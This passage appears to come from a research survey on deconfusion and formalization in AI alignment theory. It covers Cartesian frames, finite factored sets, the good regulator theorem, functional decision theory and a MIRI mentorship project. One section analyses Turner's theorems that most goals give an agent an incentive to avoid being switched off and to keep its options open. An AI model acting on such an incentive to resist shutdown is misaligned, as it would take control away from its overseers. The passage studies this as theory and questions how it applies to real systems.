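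The same mathematics describes commitments. If the driver commits never to take the country road, the first table describes her situation again, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat the committed driver as a *subagent* of the earlier one. They apply the same notion to organizations, where a personal assistant might be a subagent of both the sales department and the whole company, but not of the finance department. We can therefore describe one situation with several boundaries and work out how the resulting agents are related, which *Embedded Agency* doesn't equip us to do.

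But the framework assumes that the agent can freely choose any row. If we write the five-and-ten problem as a Cartesian frame, it becomes a table with one row worth 5 and another worth 10, and the difficulty disappears because nothing in the table represents what the agent knows about its own code. The definition also doesn't specify what an agent is. A coin with two rows, heads and tails, would satisfy it as well as the driver does. Shimi thinks Cartesian frames look promising but isn't sure they completely deconfuse the concept they are about.

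### Working out which digit came first

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) presents a second formalism, about time. It starts with a *partition*, a way of dividing a set into groups. We can think of a partition as a question whose possible answers correspond to the groups. For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, three such questions are "Is it at least 2?", "Is it odd?" and "Is it 1 or 2?"

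A *factorization* of a set is a collection of questions, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one member of the set. The first two questions form a factorization of the four numbers, since "at least 2" and "odd" together fit only 3, and each of the other combinations also fits one number. Any two of the three questions form a factorization, but all three together don't, because they have eight combinations of answers for only four numbers. The only other factorization is the single question "Which number is it?" A finite *factored set* is a finite set together with one of its factorizations, whose questions are called its *factors*.

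Garrabrant defines three more terms for any questions $X$ and $Y$ about the set:

- The *history* of $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors whose answers are enough to work out the answer to $X$.
- $X$ and $Y$ are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- $X$ is *before* $Y$ if $h(X)$ is contained in $h(Y)$, and *strictly before* it if $h(Y)$ also contains something else.

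Suppose our factors are "Is it at least 2?" and "Is it odd?" To work out whether the number is 1 or 2, we need both answers, so this question comes strictly after each factor.

An example based on Garrabrant's shows how this can reveal the order of events. Someone sends a digit over a noisy line, which transmits it correctly 90% of the time. The digit is a 1 in 40% of cases. An observer sees many pairs of digits but doesn't know which digit of each pair came first:

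| | Digit B is 0 | Digit B is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit A is 0 | 54% | 6% |
| Digit A is 1 | 4% | 36% |

The digits match in 90% of the cases where A is 0 and in 90% of those where A is 1. But they match in about 93% of the cases where B is 0 and about 86% of those where B is 1. So whether the digits match is independent of A but not of B. Let $V$ be the question "Do they match?", and suppose that this independence means that $A$ and $V$ are orthogonal. We can then show that A came first:

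1. Anyone who knows B and whether the digits match can work out A. So every factor in $h(A)$ is in $h(B)$ or $h(V)$.
2. Since $A$ and $V$ are orthogonal, no factor in $h(A)$ is in $h(V)$. So $h(A)$ is contained in $h(B)$.
3. Anyone who knows A and B can work out whether they match. The same reasoning then shows that $h(V)$ is contained in $h(B)$.
4. The digits sometimes match and sometimes don't, so $h(V)$ isn't empty. Its factors are in $h(B)$ but not in $h(A)$, so A is strictly before B.

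The argument doesn't depend on which factorization is correct, and it allows for hidden factors that the observer can't see.

The proof treats independence as orthogonality, which can go wrong. If the sender chooses 0 and 1 equally often, the digits match 90% of the time whatever B is, so $V$ is independent of both digits. The same proof would then show that A is strictly before B and that B is strictly before A, which is impossible, so at least one of the independences must be a coincidence. By Garrabrant's main theorem, two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution on the factored set, so a single table of frequencies can't establish orthogonality.

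Judea Pearl's theory of causation is the standard method for inferring causes from statistics, and it can often be used to infer the order of events too. But it starts with a list of variables that somebody has already chosen, and it has trouble when some variables determine others, such as when a third variable records whether A and B match. Garrabrant starts with only the set of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

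Garrabrant also applies the idea to a puzzle about concepts that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a symbol is a 0 or a 1 and, independently, blue or green. We could call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. These concepts seem worse than colour and number, but it is hard to explain why, because someone who grew up with "bleen" could define "blue" as "a bleen 0 or a grue 1", which is no more complicated than our definition of "bleen". In a factored set whose factors are colour and number, whether the symbol is bleen has both factors in its history, so bleen is the derived concept. If the probabilities are uneven, as with the digits, the observations can show which concepts are basic. Garrabrant describes this part of his work as speculative, and he doesn't know whether a program could always decide if one event must come before another.

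### A formula that changed with the units

A formula can also make a concept look clearer than it is. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Shimi warns against what he calls obsessive formalization, in which a researcher tired of vague discussions quickly writes down a formula that looks roughly right, then studies it instead of the original idea. Shimi's example is his own attempt to define goal-directedness in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*.

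He assumed that we know everything a system would do in every environment. A goal picks out which states to reach in each environment. For each goal, he defined four numbers:

- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes the goal.
- Generalization is how often the system reaches the goal, corrected for how easily random moves would reach it.
- Efficiency compares the number of steps the system takes with the number the best possible policy would take.
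- Explainability is how closely the system's actions match those that look best to another system trained to reach the goal.

Wentworth first objected to the title. A statistic is *sufficient* for a question if it captures all the relevant information in the data. To show that these numbers were sufficient, Shimi would have had to argue that nothing else about the system could matter, and he hadn't tried. Wentworth then pointed out that adding the same constant to the value of every action changes the explainability score but not the goal, since the best action is still the best by the same margin.

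For example, suppose we score a system by how much less its action is worth than the best action, divided by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the system chooses one worth 8, it loses 2 out of 10, or 20%. If we add 90 to both values, it loses 2 out of 100, or 2%. The system now seems to pursue the goal much more closely, though neither its behaviour nor the goal has changed.

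Wentworth argued more broadly that if several formulas give different answers but seem equally plausible, at least one of them is wrong, and we don't yet understand the concept well enough to choose. Shimi's formulas were therefore proxies, which would break down if anything optimized for a high score. Shimi agreed after a private conversation, and compared the arguments for a definition to a set of equations. If there are many solutions, as there are to $x + y = 10$, it is misleading to present one of them as *the* solution.

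Careful proofs wouldn't have fixed this. Wentworth argued that a definition is ad hoc if it matches the intuitive concept badly, whether or not it has a rigorous foundation. Newton and Leibniz had no rigorous foundation for calculus, yet their ideas fitted what people meant by speed and area. MacDermott and colleagues avoid Shimi's particular mistake because their score for goal-directedness doesn't depend on the units of utility.

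Shimi thinks the solution is to avoid getting attached to a formula, but that this is hard for people like him. He suggests distrusting any feeling of certainty about a formula, imagining that it has already failed, and looking for the cause. When he did this with a later definition of goal-directedness, he looked for cases where a goal and its opposite got almost the same score. He also recommends building several toy models that contradict one another, so that nobody can simply adopt the first. Garrabrant told Shimi that he refuses to formalize his ideas for some time, and keeps them vague until they settle into their final mathematical form.

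### Mathematicians' standards and philosophers' habits

Even researchers who keep their distance from a formula can judge it by the wrong standards. Shimi discusses three that come from mathematics:

- *Complexity*: good deconfusion rarely needs advanced mathematics. Finite factored sets begin with ways of dividing a set into groups, and Turner's work on power-seeking uses simple arguments about symmetry. Infra-Bayesianism, which uses much more advanced mathematics, may be an exception. Advanced tools can still help people study a simple definition, as they do with simple statements about whole numbers.
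- *Elegance*: if an elegant model leaves out an important part of the concept, accuracy matters more.
- *Generality*: if only ordinary geometric spaces will ever come up, proving the result for every abstract kind of space is a distraction.

Garrabrant's decision to stick to finite sets fits the last point. He thinks the infinite case is interesting and important, but it isn't even clear how to define the history of a question there.

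Shimi thinks these standards do most damage to newcomers, who conclude that they need years of mathematics before they can contribute. But he advises people trained in philosophy, or in social sciences other than economics, to try making more formal models, because such models are rare or unpopular in those fields and people trained there are already suspicious of them. This seems right, though a person's degree is only a rough guide to whether they are likely to value formal models too much or too little.

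### Does a finished deconfusion always have a formalism?

Shimi wrote in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) that deconfusion matters, not formalization. Bensinger replied in the comments that Pearl's theory of causation, a standard example of turning philosophy into mathematics, had removed real confusion about causes and wasn't "merely formalizing" something. Shimi answered that finite factored sets cast doubt on some of Pearl's assumptions, so even a very successful formalism may not be the right one. He regards mathematical models as tools for clarifying the intuitions behind them.

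Another commenter took the stronger position that a completely deconfused concept should, almost by definition, have a natural formalization, and that anyone who sees it will recognize the original idea. On this view, someone who thinks they understand a concept but can't formalize it should worry that they don't understand it. The commenter compared this to Yudkowsky's question of whether we understand a property well enough to write a computer program that has it. The program doesn't have to be useful, since its purpose is to test our understanding.

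Shimi replied that how much precision we need depends on the use. A programmer who wants to build a concept into software needs a formalization. Many other uses don't need one, and he listed ideas that had helped alignment researchers without being fully formal, including deception and the claim that almost any goal leads to certain subgoals. He accepted that we should be able to express a concept as a mathematical model or a program once we have totally deconfused it, but he thought people too easily conclude that deconfusion is useless until then.

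The two therefore disagreed mostly about emphasis. The commenter's claim is hard to test, because any concept that resists formalization could count as incompletely deconfused. The disagreement matters more for deciding what to do next, and the history of the intentional stance supports both sides. People could use Dennett's informal description for decades before Orseau and colleagues turned it into a calculation. The calculation then raised questions that were not apparent in the informal version, such as which goals to include.

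Wentworth and Shimi had a similar exchange about *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, a list of advice by Wentworth. Shimi objected that there isn't always a "right" way to make a concept precise, and that a neat version can hide parts of the phenomenon. Wentworth answered that when there is no right version, the concepts were usually already confused. Another participant wanted researchers to be free to ask, in each case, why we should expect a simple formalization to exist. That seems reasonable, since our success in formalizing infinity is little evidence that "agent" has an equally simple definition.

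### Two opposite mistakes

Wentworth's list includes two opposite mistakes. Some people never make their abstract ideas precise, so they miss most of the value of the work. Others make them precise too early and adopt ad hoc definitions. He describes his own work on abstraction as avoiding both. He began with examples and the intuition that abstraction throws away information about a thing but keeps whatever matters far away from it. He then spent most of the project finding a mathematical version that fitted all the examples and let him prove the intuition.

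He advises people who formalize too early to derive the basic categories instead of assuming them. For example, researchers who want to understand a neural network may look for structure in its connections or in patterns across its activity. Anyone who settles on one of these at the start will probably miss structure that shows up only in the other. He suggests changing one well-understood feature of the network's training environment and then looking at what changes inside the network.

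Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on logical induction with Garrabrant, makes a more sweeping objection in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). He argues that minds are large and complicated, that their parts depend on one another, and that we don't yet know how to think about many of their features. Researchers who discuss only tidy empirical or mathematical things, he says, will be "stumbling around hopelessly under the streetlight", like someone who looks for lost keys where the light is good. He thinks researchers have barely addressed basic questions such as what values are.

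In the discussion of his post, he imagines people in ancient Greece trying to reach the Moon. He compares most research on the foundations of agency to mathematicians playing around, which is healthy and eventually leads to the calculus a rocket designer needs, but takes a very long time. He doesn't know what would work faster. He also warns that he gives his advice without evidence and calls his view of method basically a guess.

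The objection that researchers who use tidy formalisms are avoiding the real question fits some formalisms better than others. Cartesian frames describe an agent's options without mentioning what it values or how it thinks. The five-and-ten problem is just as tidy, but it exposed a difficulty that any mind that reasons about itself might face, and finding it didn't require understanding a whole mind. Tidiness alone therefore doesn't justify the objection, but it is a warning sign if researchers can't state the question they care about in the formalism.

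### Signs that it is time for mathematics, or too soon

In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, Wentworth says he thinks that people who define their terms in a piece with no mathematics are probably making a mistake, and that a few examples would work better. Definitions become necessary when someone is ready to do mathematics, and choosing them often takes informal work first. The cases in this report suggest more specific signs of when to formalize.

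Words are probably enough if:

- people need to notice an assumption or sort a pile of problems, as with Alexei and Emmy
- they still disagree about the clearest examples, so a formula would only take sides
- two formulas that give different answers look equally good, or a formula contains a number that nobody can justify, as Shimi's did

It is probably time for mathematics if:

- a program has to use the concept, or somebody wants to measure it
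- people agree on the rules but can't reliably predict what follows, as when nearly all the computer scientists were wrong about two DUPOCs
- the argument is that something is impossible, which requires stating exactly what we have assumed
- people accept the same sentence but apply it differently, as with "searches internally"

These signs can conflict. Filan wants to inspect a trained program to see whether it performs optimization, which calls for mathematics, but the rival definitions still classify livers and thermostats differently. It makes sense then to write down several formulas as experiments, without building a theory on any of them yet.

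## Telling insight from clever formalism

Researchers who have a formalism must still judge whether it explains the original concept or is just clever mathematics. A proof can't settle this because, as Kennedy points out in *Gödel's Turing*, how well a definition fits an informal concept is a philosophical question, not a mathematical one. Experiments don't settle it either. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, explains that research on agents isn't really science, where a theory earns trust by predicting new observations, or mathematics, where a theorem only has to follow from its axioms.

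It helps to start with a success that hardly anyone disputes and ask what made it convincing.

### Turing's analysis of computation

David Hilbert's 1928 decision problem asks whether a mechanical procedure can determine if any given formula in a basic system of logic is provable. We could show that such a procedure exists by presenting one, but to show that none exists, we need to know exactly what counts as a mechanical procedure.

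Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began with a person calculating on paper, which is what the word "computer" then meant. He argued that such a person works within narrow limits:

- They could do all their work on a strip of paper divided into squares, because a two-dimensional page is convenient but never essential.
- They use a finite number of symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would look too similar to tell apart.
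- They can take in only so many squares at a glance. Nobody can see immediately whether a row of nines has fifteen digits or sixteen.
- They have a finite number of relevant states of mind, for the same reason that they have a finite number of symbols.
- In one step they change at most one symbol, or move their attention a limited distance.

A person's next step in a calculation depends only on the symbols in view and their state of mind, so a machine with a finite table of rules can do the same work. For readers who distrusted talk about states of mind, Turing imagined someone who stops after every step and leaves a note that replaces the state of mind by explaining how to continue.

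According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Alonzo Church independently proposed a very different definition of computable functions from Alan Turing's, based on repeated substitution in formulas. Church's definition covers the same functions as Turing's, and so does every later attempt at an exact definition. Kurt Gödel valued this agreement because it meant the concept was "not depending on the formalism chosen".

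Gödel called Church's proposed definition of computability "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and apparently accepted it only after he saw Turing's. Since the two definitions cover the same functions, Turing must have also contributed a reason to believe that the definition was correct. The logician Emil Post complained that Church had disguised a hypothesis as a definition and so hidden the need to keep checking it.

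Turing's analysis also went beyond the original question. It showed that no procedure solves Hilbert's problem, as Church had shown a few months earlier. It led to the universal machine, which can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. And it allowed Gödel to extend his incompleteness theorem from one system to every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic.

### From one success to a set of tests

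Rudolf Carnap listed four things to look for when we replace a vague concept with a precise one: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity means preserving the concept's intended uses, and that Carnap didn't offer the list as necessary or sufficient conditions. A definition can therefore depart from ordinary speech, as when zoologists improved the concept of a fish by excluding whales, because the narrower concept supports more general laws.

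Almost anyone who invents a formalism will think that it meets Carnap's criteria. Turing's case suggests some questions that are harder to answer too generously:

- Does the formalism answer questions it wasn't built for? Turing's definition did this for Gödel's theorem.
- Do independent routes lead to it, as Church's work did?
- Does the conclusion survive a change of arbitrary choices? Turing's person might see five squares at a glance or fifty, and the class of computable numbers stays the same.
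- Can other people use it without its author? Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory on it. An imprecise theory is more like a helpful analogy, which supports at most one. Programmers have built many levels on the idea of a universal machine.

Wentworth's standard of a "true name" also requires a formalization to hold up under optimization pressure. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he tells the story of a Soviet factory that was told to make as many nails as possible and made tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, it made lumps of steel. Each measure had been a reasonable guide to useful nails until the factory had a reason to exploit it.

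Many people conclude that every measure will fail in this way. Wentworth's counterexample is a device that leaks radio signals. Its designers might make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, but correlation detects only some kinds of dependence. Suppose the internal signal $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio leaks its square, $L = X^2$. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper can always tell whether $X$ is 0. *Mutual information* captures every kind of dependence:

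$$I(X;L) = \sum_{x,l} p(x,l) \log_2 \frac{p(x,l)}{p(x)\,p(l)}$$

The mutual information here is about 0.92 bits. If it were zero, no eavesdropper, however clever, could learn anything from the leak. Mutual information is therefore a true name for what the designers cared about, and correlation is only a proxy.

A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that mutual information in a real device is never exactly zero. Wentworth replied that measures fail under pressure because they don't generalize, not because they are approximate. To see why, suppose that a proxy $\hat{u}$ is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $u$. Let $\hat{x}$ be the option that looks best by the proxy, and $x^*$ the option that is really best. Then

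$$u(\hat{x}) \ge \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge \hat{u}(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

so we lose at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard we optimize. The number of nails was a bad proxy because its error was largest exactly where the factory went looking.

Quantilizers are Demski's counterexample to this standard. If a quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of ordinary actions, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. Therefore

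$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{1}{q} \times P(\text{catastrophe from an ordinary action})$$

Suppose that one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic:

| The quantilizer picks from | Greatest chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| the best 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| the best 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| the best 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| the best millionth | no guarantee |

A quantilizer therefore isn't a true name for safety, but *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats it as a model of good work, partly because the quantilizer assumes so little about what a catastrophe is. It seems reasonable to relax Wentworth's standard and require only that we can work out in advance where a formalism will stop being reliable. The inequality lets us do this, whereas the planners had no such warning about nails.

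### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in some state $S$, a regulator that takes some action $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that depends on both. They count regulation as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The proof is short:

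1. Suppose that in some state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. We could then make it choose more often whichever action leads to the outcome that is more likely overall. This makes the outcome more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all.
3. An optimal regulator's actions in any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and nothing is lost if it always takes the same one.

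The simplest optimal regulator has a fixed action for each state, and this is all that "model" means in Conant and Ashby's theorem. They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though "unnecessarily complex", which contradicts the word "every" in their title. They also note that "model" has so many meanings that adjusting the definition might seem to make "practically any assertion one likes" true.

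In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth says the original paper on the theorem may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a mathematics paper. He points out that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, so a regulator that copied the state as its output would count as a model without having to work anything out.

A high citation count doesn't prove that others use a theorem, since people can cite a paper without using its result. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations for the theorem, but according to a commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the mathematician John Baez got stuck trying to read the original paper and had to guess at its main point.

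The conclusion also depends on measuring success by entropy. The same commenter imagines a regulator that could fight litter in the streets but would sometimes fail. If it does nothing, the streets are reliably full of rubbish, so by this measure it counts as a good regulator. Another reader answered that "good" in the paper means only that the outcome is regular. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help anyone who cites the theorem to argue about how to run a society. Wentworth showed that we can translate maximizing utility into minimizing entropy, but he conceded that the original proof doesn't work with his translation.

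His repair adds conditions under which a regulator does have to store a model. Suppose a forecaster studies the weather in the morning, leaves herself the shortest note she can, and later uses only the note to decide whether to accept a bet on rain. If every bet will be at even odds, the note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not. If the bets can be at any odds, the note must distinguish a 30% chance of rain from a 40% chance, because some bet is worth taking in one case and not in the other. Distinguishing two mornings that both give 30% would waste space. The shortest note that always leads to the best decision therefore records exactly the probability of rain.

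Wentworth's general result has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can pose many different problems. Whenever two sets of early evidence lead to different beliefs about the system, at least one of these problems must have a different best answer.

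What the regulator stores is then equivalent to its probabilities for the state of the system given the early evidence.

Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models supports a similar conclusion with a different argument, though it also relies on an agent that can handle many different bets. Wentworth's theorem is about what the regulator stores, while theirs is about what we can infer from the agent's behaviour.

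*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach, which treats the model as something an observer attributes to the system. The observer decides which situations count as good, such as a room between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of joint states of agent and environment, all of them good, that the two never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses things. Different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system, and the beliefs may be trivial.

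By Conant and Ashby's definition, the guard who keeps a door shut by leaning on it is a model of the building. Wentworth's theorem doesn't require him to have a model, because he needs no stored information. For Virgo and colleagues, an observer can attribute a model to him, but a trivial one. The definitions of computation all picked out the same functions, whereas these definitions of "model" give different answers in a simple case. The separate results support the claim that a system facing many different problems needs information about its world, which is narrower than the claim in Conant and Ashby's title.

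Applying even that claim takes work. One reader suggested treating a neural network's training data as the early information, its weights as the note, and the images it later classifies as the second stage. Another reader argued that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will therefore build and use internal models, though real training data may not be varied enough to make every difference in belief matter. Wentworth called the second reader's points basically correct but said each type of network would need a careful setup.

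### Theorems about seeking power

Another reader proposed a link between models and power. If power is the ability to achieve many different goals, an agent that wants to estimate its own power has to know how well it could do at each of them. Wentworth expected a theorem along these lines to hold.

Turner had made a similar idea of power precise. He wanted to prove the common claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open. With co-authors, he defined the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

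$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Each goal is a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number, and we draw the goals from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent can collect starting from $s$, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, a number below 1. We subtract the reward for the present state, which the agent gets anyway, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

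Suppose an agent can go left and be switched off forever, or go right into a room with three exits, each leading to a state where it stays forever. If we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 0.5, because only one reward is available there. The room has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three rewards.

An agent that cares about the long run goes right unless being switched off has the highest reward of the four final states. For any four different rewards, the highest is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible ways to assign them to the final states. Turner and his co-authors proved much more general results of this kind, which rest on symmetries between the options.

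The theorems hold under some changes of assumptions, since a 2022 follow-up paper extended them from optimal agents to a much broader class of decision-makers that we can redirect towards different targets. Turner had already used the idea of measuring an agent's ability to achieve many goals in work on side effects, where he penalized an AI for changing that ability. The idea therefore has two uses, though the same researcher found both.

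The count still depends on how we divide up the world. Suppose we distinguish ten switched-off final states, according to where the machine was standing. There are now thirteen final states, and the best one is a switched-off state in ten cases out of thirteen. The theorem is still true, but it now favours being switched off. Anyone who applies it has to justify counting some differences between states and ignoring others.

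Turner later worried about a different step, the one from the theorems to predictions about real systems. In 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the formalism and thought it captured meaningful concepts. But he also wrote that the papers treat the reward as the agent's goal. In practice, training uses rewards to shape a system's behaviour, and the system may not end up pursuing reward. He sometimes imagines retracting the best-known paper, because it may mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a useful guide to what training will produce.

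His doubts are about how other people used the result. They don't undermine the definition of power or the counting argument, both of which made vague claims about "most goals" easier to examine. A formalism can clarify the question it was built to answer and still be a poor guide to other questions its readers care about.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares offer functional decision theory as a better account of rational choice than causal and evidential decision theory. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. It also permits smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't depend on that procedure.

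Functional decision theory also does well in a case where causal and evidential decision theory both do badly. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver who is excellent at reading people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her \$1,000 when they arrive. Paying can't help him once he is in town, so he won't pay if he follows causal or evidential decision theory. The driver can see this and leaves him behind. If he follows functional decision theory, he would pay, so she gives him the ride.

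The philosopher William MacAskill replies with a case in which this reasoning is unappealing. An agent has to take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs \$100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb in the left-hand box and knows from a note that she predicted the right-hand one. Functional decision theory still recommends taking the left-hand box, even though the agent will burn to death.

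Its defenders answer that we should judge the whole policy. An agent who always takes the left-hand box will almost never find a bomb in it, so the policy costs

$$10^{-24} \times \text{the value of the agent's life}$$

on average, compared with \$100 for always taking the right-hand box. The left-hand policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10^{26}$ dollars. MacAskill can accept this calculation and still object that the agent already knows it is in the unlucky case. The two sides disagree about whether a rational choice is one that follows the best policy or one that does best in the situation at hand.

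The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point without a predictor. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. He would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore advises him to have children, though nothing he does can affect his own birth. A defender can reply that a family with any other rule would have died out, but the advice is still odd for someone who already exists.

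MacAskill's most damaging objection is that functional decision theory seems to depend on arbitrary choices. The theory has to determine which things in the world run the same procedure as the agent. Two calculators might be identical except that one shows a minus sign exactly where the other doesn't. They compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing on both, but the same function in different notation if its meaning is reversed on one of them. The physical facts don't seem to settle which description is right, yet the theory's advice can depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares also have no general method for working out what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it doesn't give, which was the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

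The evidence from other routes is mixed. Neal's recent argument for taking one box against a predictor who simulates the agent uses causal decision theory, so agreement about that case doesn't show that we need functional decision theory. The 2020 paper on functional decision theory in an evolutionary environment has agents that follow the theory compete with agents that follow its rivals, which shows that people other than its authors can work with it in simple cases. Rice and Manheim observed in 2022 that MIRI-style research focused almost entirely on functional decision theory, while academic philosophers mostly compared the causal and evidential theories.

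The theory has helped separate questions that people used to treat as one, such as whether we are evaluating acts, policies or procedures. It doesn't yet meet the standard Turing set, because its central term, the agent's decision procedure, has no definition that gives the same answer no matter who applies it.

### Where the tests conflict

Logical induction does better than these three cases, with some gaps:

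| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fits ordinary uses | mostly | It meets twelve of the seventeen requirements, but often only in the long run |
| Answers questions it wasn't built for | yes | Ten of the twelve followed from a criterion designed around the other two |
| Independent routes | partly | Most of the requirements it meets are much older, but it has nothing like the match between Turing and Church |
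| Survives arbitrary changes | partly | The long-run theorems don't depend on the order of the traders, but the price on a given day does |
| Others can use it | yes, in theory | Oesterheld and colleagues built an account of choice on similar ideas, but the algorithm is too slow to run |
| Holds up under pressure | partly | No fast trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk, but a slower one might |

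Readers could reasonably judge the result differently. Someone who wants to know how confident to be in a conjecture today will care most about the prices on particular days, and may call the result a clever formalism. The prices' long-run behavior may be enough for a reader who wondered whether uncertainty about mathematics made sense at all.

Some of the tests also conflict. A definition that departs from ordinary judgement may be more fruitful, as zoologists' narrower concept of fish was, but anyone whose definition gives a strange verdict can make this defence. Zoologists could point to laws that their concept made possible. In the bomb case, defenders of functional decision theory can point to better average results, but only by assuming the standard that MacAskill rejects.

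Wide application can be a bad sign too. Conant and Ashby's definition of a model applies to almost any system that responds consistently, so we learn little about any of them by applying it. We should ask whether a formalism could have given the wrong answer to a new question, not just how many questions it covers. Turing's definition would have failed if someone had found a calculation that a person could do by rote and his machines couldn't.

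Independent routes are also hard to count when researchers share a community, examples and sometimes a mentor. Virgo and colleagues, who come from artificial life research, provide a stronger check on Wentworth's idea of a model than a second post on the same forum would, even though their answer differs from his.

Simplicity is largely a matter of taste, and Carnap put it last of his four criteria. Turing's machines are clumsy compared with Church's notation, so mathematicians who wanted elegance might well have preferred Church's version. Gödel found Turing's more convincing because each restriction on the machine corresponds to a restriction on the person it imitates. Researchers who propose a formula for "agent" or "goal" can try to justify it the same way, by explaining what fact about agents or goals makes each part necessary.

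## Working with weak feedback and deciding when to stop

Turing's arguments could persuade Gödel because Turing had a finished definition to defend. Researchers who are still confused may work for months without knowing whether they are making progress. The best-documented example is the team that worked with Soares at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, whose members compared their experiences in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues.

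### One week in six

The team started with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen in May. Soares talked with them for about four hours a day, one week in every six or so. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be harder for him.

Their first aim was to "characterize the sharp left turn", the danger that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Barnett recalls that they began by asking how various plans for safe AI would fail, and hoped to write something like *Risks from Learned Optimization* about it. They then tried to understand how Soares thinks, and ended up looking for basic insights into idealized goal-directed thinking. They usually dropped a problem after a few days to a few months, once they decided it was intractable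 or not what they wanted. Kwa says they learned very little from the problems they dropped. In Gillen's work on the Bayes-net agent, by contrast, each failure showed what the next version had to do.

Some of the lost time came from a misunderstanding. Soares later seemed to think the goal from the beginning had been to understand cognition, but Barnett remembers it differently. Barnett thinks they would have chosen better problems if they had known this, and that they often lost months on work Soares considered unpromising. They understood what he wanted around June 2023, but by then it was "too little, too late".

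### Four verdicts and a reply

Kwa was disappointed with the results and found the process frustrating. In March 2023 he cut his time on the project to a quarter because he realized it wasn't producing enough concrete problems to work on. He did learn to think more concretely about cognition, which was the main skill Soares was trying to teach. He also says the team had no reason to expect to do better without Soares, since the point of the project was to learn his approach.

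Gillen was very positive about the experience. He says he learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although the project did not solve any part of alignment. He estimates that poor communication with Soares made the work take about twice as long, but he found Soares's criticism in the last few months extremely valuable. Hebbar was still fairly excited about a direction he had started in late June, which he says he would never have found without Soares. Barnett's view was between Kwa's and Gillen's. He was disappointed by the lack of progress, but he had become much better at seeing why a proposal would fail.

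Timing may explain part of this disagreement. Gillen arrived shortly before the team understood what Soares wanted, and Hebbar's new direction began shortly after, when Kwa was already part-time.

After skimming the dialogue, Soares replied that Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and that he had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much personal attention. They settled for what he calls a "sad/grudging shot", with occasional attention from him. He thinks this explains much of what otherwise looks like avoidable error.

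Soares and Kwa also remember the search for concrete problems differently. Kwa asked which projects outside the main direction Soares would approve of, and spent months on two of them without much progress. He then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either. Soares remembers saying that he didn't see how such projects would help, but that Kwa should follow his curiosity. Both accounts could be accurate if Soares gave permission and Kwa took it for a recommendation.

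### What the team would have changed

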